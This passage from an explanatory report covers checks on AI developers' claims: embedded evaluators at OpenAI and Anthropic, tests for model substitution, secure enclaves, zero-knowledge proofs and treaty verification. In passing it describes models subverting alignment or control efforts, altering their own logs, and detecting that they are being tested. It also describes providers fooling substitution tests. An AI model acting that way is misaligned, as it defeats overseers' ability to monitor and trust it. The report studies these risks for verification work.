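The claim about internal use is an absence claim, but it is easier to verify than a promise that a model will never misbehave. It concerns the past, so evaluators could in principle search a finite set of logs. METR's experience shows that this would be difficult in practice, because the logs may be incomplete, too long for people to read, or altered by the model itself. The claim that the developer would detect subversive reasoning is harder to verify, because it covers reasoning that no model has produced yet. Evaluators could test it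 by planting examples and counting how many the developer's monitors miss.

OpenAI put part of its promise into practice on 16 November 2026 by signing agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert efforts to align or control them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If the work began when Apollo announced it, it will last until March 2027.

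The agreement gives Apollo "scoped rules of access", which may allow less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a much weaker promise than Altman's, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

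Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The company acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

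### Money, staff and the right to publish

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. That partnership appears to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators should do no other significant business with the company. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but the Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

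Few evaluators can afford to do that on a large scale. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". METR accepts free computing but no fees, which gives it one less reason to please a developer. It still depends on donors, and on the developer for the computing it needed to read the transcripts.

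In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from taking part in evaluations of that developer. This rule deals with the conflict of interest for employees who own shares, but Apollo itself still needs developers to invite it back.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. American accountants who audit listed companies already answer to such a body. These rules would help most in a market with many auditors, because a regulator that disqualified one of only a few qualified groups might have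 trouble replacing it.

Staff numbers are small for the amount of work. Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months, within the range of 10 to 100 that Stein and colleagues estimated for probing a single model for dangerous abilities. But Apollo's six people have to cover training, testing and internal use while OpenAI keeps developing new models.

If Apollo finds no subversion, then to judge that finding, readers will need to know which logs it searched and which it could not see. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR had a similar right in August and used it to list what its investigation left out. NPR reports that evaluators otherwise have less power than the companies they assess, because there are no uniform rules.

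Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and a spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. It signed the four agreements the following month.

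Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may also break a confidentiality rule. In its letter, the Forum calls for candid conversations with staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. If an agreement listed what employees may tell evaluators and protected those who kept to the list, both sides could more easily tell when someone had broken the rules.

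## Technical demonstrations of what ran on a computer

An evaluator who spends four months inside a company cannot be sure that patients will be using the model he examined a week later. The company can replace it in minutes, and the new model may look the same in a chat window. Several technical methods could let outsiders check which model ran, on which data and with what result, without relying on the company's word. The evidence in this section therefore concerns the conduct of developers and states.

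### Which model is answering?

Of the six claims about the hospital chatbot, identity is the easiest to verify for anyone who can compare the files. But patients and regulators see only the answers, and a company has a reason to switch models, because smaller ones cost less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of substitution. A provider can use a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so needs less memory. It can also use the genuine model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Some substitutions may be innocent, as when a busy service diverts requests to a spare model.

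A mismatch between a tested model and the released one came to light in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and this version took second place. The version Meta released for download came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta had described its entry as experimental, so this was closer to poor disclosure than to fraud, but anyone who downloaded the model because of its ranking got a different version from the one ranked second. A company can also enter many versions and publicise only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study which found that one frontier developer had tested 27 private versions on the same site and then published the top scorer.

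Irena Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical test for substitution in 2024. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, and collects many answers from each. The version that Cai and colleagues used counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and combines the average counts as follows:

gap = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

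Suppose two answers from the same source match in 30 positions on average. If the service is running the claimed model, answers from different sources also match in 30 positions on average, and the gap is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match in only 20, the gap is 30 + 30 − 40 = 20. Chance alone produces small gaps, so the auditor pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and checks whether the real gap is larger than at least 95% of the gaps from the random splits. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

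Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker against subtle changes. With smaller models, it usually detected a quantised copy in only about 5% of trials, no better than its false alarm rate. Classifiers that recognise a model by its writing style also did no better than guessing on quantised copies, although the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false answer. The probabilities that a model gives to each word are stronger evidence, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not supply them. A dishonest provider could also pass a test by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

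Newer tests are good at catching crude swaps of one model for another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. It compares a relay's answers with a stored statistical fingerprint of the claimed model. The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, and the evidence against each substitute was clearly stronger than the evidence against a genuine model.

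Subtler cases are harder to judge because honest providers also change their settings. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that many tests compare a service with a single reference configuration, so a provider that only edits its hidden instructions can appear to be cheating. Fingerprints can also miss a real substitution, since a model derived from the claimed one may still resemble it more than any other. This would be a serious gap for the hospital, because the most likely substitute is a retrained version of the tested chatbot.

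*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test of individual answers intended to distinguish honest changes of settings from the substitution of another model. Changing the settings makes all of a service's answers somewhat more or less probable under the claimed model, whereas a substitute produces some answers that remain improbable under any settings. The researchers collected 143,955 answers, many of them from 26 honest services. The paper reports that, with only 200 requests, other tests that allowed for the same honest settings could not detect a provider that replaced a tenth of its answers.

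This method needs the claimed model's probabilities. Anyone can calculate them for an open model, but the health regulator would need the company's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control how a service generates its answers. They could probably detect that a company had swapped the chatbot for an unrelated model, but could not establish that nothing had changed since March.

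### Secrets on both sides

A regulator with a copy of the weights could answer the question much more easily, but few companies would share one. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that test questions could stay secret.

The stakes are higher for states. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security: the information that shows compliance also exposes a weakness. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that inspections would reveal the security apparatus protecting his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification procedure, in part because thorough checks might reveal the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. Similarly, an army that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where they all are.

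The verifier's tests also have to stay secret, or a prover can train a model to pass them. This can happen by accident when test questions end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions are dangerous in themselves. For example, Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge.

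Developers can promise not to record an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator then has to trust them, and verification is meant to reduce the need for trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. In a standard illustration of the problem from cryptography, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They need a machine that takes both balances, reports who is richer and deletes everything else.

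### How protected hardware works

Confidential computing provides something close to this machine. The protected area inside a chip is called an enclave. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who do not trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
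2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The owner of the building can read the memory but cannot make sense of it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the layer below computes a short value from its contents. The chip signs the full set of values, which produces the attestation.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects. The attestation must also include a random number that the party has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
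5. Only then do the parties send in the model and the test questions, both encrypted. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A short value identifies a piece of software without revealing what the software does, so the parties also need source code that anyone can read and rebuild into an identical file. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch.

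Developers may want to hide some of their code as well as their weights. Trask and colleagues propose that the enclave let hidden code call only operations on an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but exclude anything that could send data over a network. The evaluator could then be fairly confident that the hidden code was not copying the questions, even without knowing how the code worked.

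The same method could show whether patients are using the hospital chatbot that was evaluated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest checking that the code and weights in protected hardware are the same during evaluation as in deployment. If the company ran the chatbot in enclaves, a patient's app could compare the attestation with the values from March and refuse to connect if they differed. Every patient's app would have to make this check, since the company could otherwise run a few protected machines for the regulator and cheaper machines for everyone else.

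### From stand-ins to real secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed such an evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the rehearsal. It used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and used an Nvidia H100 chip.

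Each organisation first provided a made-up version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both organisations then read and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The test could run without the researcher seeing the weights or Anthropic seeing the questions. But the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

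The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Since the model and the questions were public, the two sides mainly learned how such an approval process works.

Harack writes that the code ran on "private data from multiple organizations" and that the approach could be applied at scale today. OpenMined's own account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, contradicts the first statement. It says that the pilot used public material and did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

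In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights are private, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research organisation, tested the model with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, taken from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. The technical paper describes how the tests ran but not how well the model did.

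The pilot still depended heavily on trust in Google. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud provider, as long as the provider does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. Here Google was the cloud provider, the evaluators were testing Google's model, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company. They add that outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software, and that Google did not make all of the model's code available for inspection. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which is reasonable for a friendly evaluator, but a rival government would not accept it.

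Flash Lite also ran on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many connected chips. Trask and colleagues had warned after the 2024 rehearsal that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. The loss of speed is a smaller obstacle, because protection slows the chips by less than 5%. Most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has joined this research through an agreement with OpenMined.

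Attackers have extracted secrets from earlier protected chips by measuring side effects such as timing, or by disturbing a chip until it made a mistake. Manufacturers have learned from these attacks, but verification makes the hardware difficult to secure. Its designers wanted to protect a customer's data from the owner of the machine. A prover who runs the model in its own building has unlimited time alone with the chip and a reason to falsify its reports. If the prover extracts the private key, it can sign a false attestation that looks exactly like a genuine one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

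### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness because it relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the chatbot's weights. For each answer, it can then generate a proof that the committed weights give that answer to the question asked. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

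Cai and colleagues say that such proofs add substantial overhead for large language models, and they regard protected hardware as more efficient. Haochen Sun and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Cai and colleagues cite, reported generating a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. A model of that size normally answers in seconds, and the largest models are many times bigger.

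But a regulator could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Suppose the company commits to all of the day's answers before the regulator chooses 30 at random. If a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 came from it, and the company could not prove that answer. The 30 proofs would take seven and a half hours of computing at 15 minutes each. Catching a company that substituted one answer in 100,000 would require about 300,000 proofs, or more than eight years of computing on one machine.

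### Commitments now, checks later

Harack and colleagues use commitments to separate a computation from its inspection. To make a commitment, a computer puts the data through a function that always gives the same short value for the same input. Changing a single letter of the input changes the value completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. The prover first combines the data with a random number, because otherwise a verifier could discover the data by calculating the value for every likely input and checking which one matched.

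Suppose two states agree not to train AI models on the genomes of dangerous viruses. While one state trains a model, its hardware records commitments to the training data, code and weights, and only these short values leave the building. Months later, the state brings the data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Machines there recompute the values and compare them with the originals. If they match, the other state's secret program searches the data for viral genomes, and only the finding of whether the training complied leaves the data centre.

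A matching value proves that the state has produced the data it committed to, but not that the computer was using that data at the time, so the scheme needs hardware that makes the commitments itself. Harack and colleagues suggest using the confidential computing already built into leading AI chips, or a recording device on the network cables that commits to everything entering or leaving a group of chips. For the recording device, inspectors would have to confirm that no other cables connect to the group, and then keep watching the site.

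Rival states could build the network recording device together, because it does one simple job and does not need the most advanced manufacturing. A state can never be certain what a rival's supplier has put inside a finished advanced chip, because nobody can examine the chip's whole structure without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy the recording devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features in AI chips would take years to spread. But they say nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network scheme would be at full scale.

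### What states could verify

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
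| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are the judgements of Harack and colleagues, who deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot concentrate on the big ones. They also assume that better algorithms will let developers do much more with the same number of chips, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. The "political limits" arise because a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them.

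Although otherwise pessimistic, the last column assumes that governments spend five years building the equipment and let each other inspect it. Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable without that commitment.

The "No" for data centres today is compatible with Harack's view that existing tools are good enough to start with commercial models, because the tasks are different. A company that agrees to a test has to demonstrate one result about one declared model, and a regulator can punish it for cheating. A treaty on data centres has to cover every relevant computation in a country, including any that the government is hiding, and the government can attack the hardware with the resources of an intelligence service. Existing tools could handle the commercial case at modest scale, as the Gemini pilot suggests, if the evaluator trusts the developer to some extent.

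Other researchers rely more on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each of the six is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. The human layers could start soon, but nobody knows how effective they would be. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues trust people less and would not have a treaty rely on them alone.

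If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But some layers could fail together, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is probably truer of a power sensor and a spy than of a whistleblower and an interviewee. Their scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, but those chips need not be in one place, so verifiers would have to look for large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

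Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical inspection. They think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to have fast links within the group but only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text needed to answer users' questions, but not the much larger flow of data that many groups need to train one model together. Inspectors could check this limit by examining the cables, without seeing any code. But Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe still need years of research.

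The three reports broadly agree that verification between states is achievable, but they are not fully independent. Scher also co-wrote Harack's report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both Harack's and Baker's.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 are a precedent for checking one fact without exposing other secrets. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled it went on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and part of which closely resembled the SS-20. From 1988 American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans measured the railway wagons and X-rayed part of each missile inside its container, so they could tell which missile it was without learning everything about its design. Harack and colleagues credit new verification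 methods with helping to make the treaty possible.

### What an attested score leaves open

Suppose all of this technology works, and the health regulator receives an attestation that the model now in service answered 5,000 secret dosing questions safely. The regulator can be confident that the company did not swap the model, train it on the questions or invent the score. But even with no unsafe answers in the test, the rate of lethal advice could still be one in 1,667, or higher if the questions were unlike those patients ask or the chatbot detected that it was being tested.

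Isaac and colleagues compare a leaked benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance. Double-blind evaluation solves that problem, but a model may still detect that it is being tested.

The same gap affects Harack's suggestion that developers could prove that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge. His suggestion is more promising than his example of a model that will not lie, because training data is finite and a program can search all of it. Someone would still have to define dangerous knowledge precisely enough for the program to detect it. A model might also combine facts from harmless documents into dangerous knowledge that none of them contains.

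The researchers who design these systems mostly accept the point. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation was at an early stage. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier may be able to confirm that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, but that someone must separately work out whether the limit addresses the danger policymakers were worried about.

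Secrecy can make a bad test harder to notice. Researchers have found many faulty benchmarks by criticising published questions, but outsiders cannot examine questions that only the evaluator has seen. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", methods for showing that a secret test does what its owner claims, and accept that these may never be perfect. A regulator could also publish a random tenth of its questions after each round and replace them with new ones.

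Protected hardware could improve the tests by making companies more willing to allow white-box access. The regulator could suppress the chatbot's awareness of being tested, or search its internal activity for signs of deception, without holding a copy of the weights. The reliability of the result would still depend on the method. At Votkinsk, inspectors could use X-ray images to check compliance with the treaty because they knew how an SS-20 differed from an SS-25. Nobody knows what a hidden objective reliably looks like inside a model, so an enclave could run the best available search for one and return an authentic result that is still wrong.
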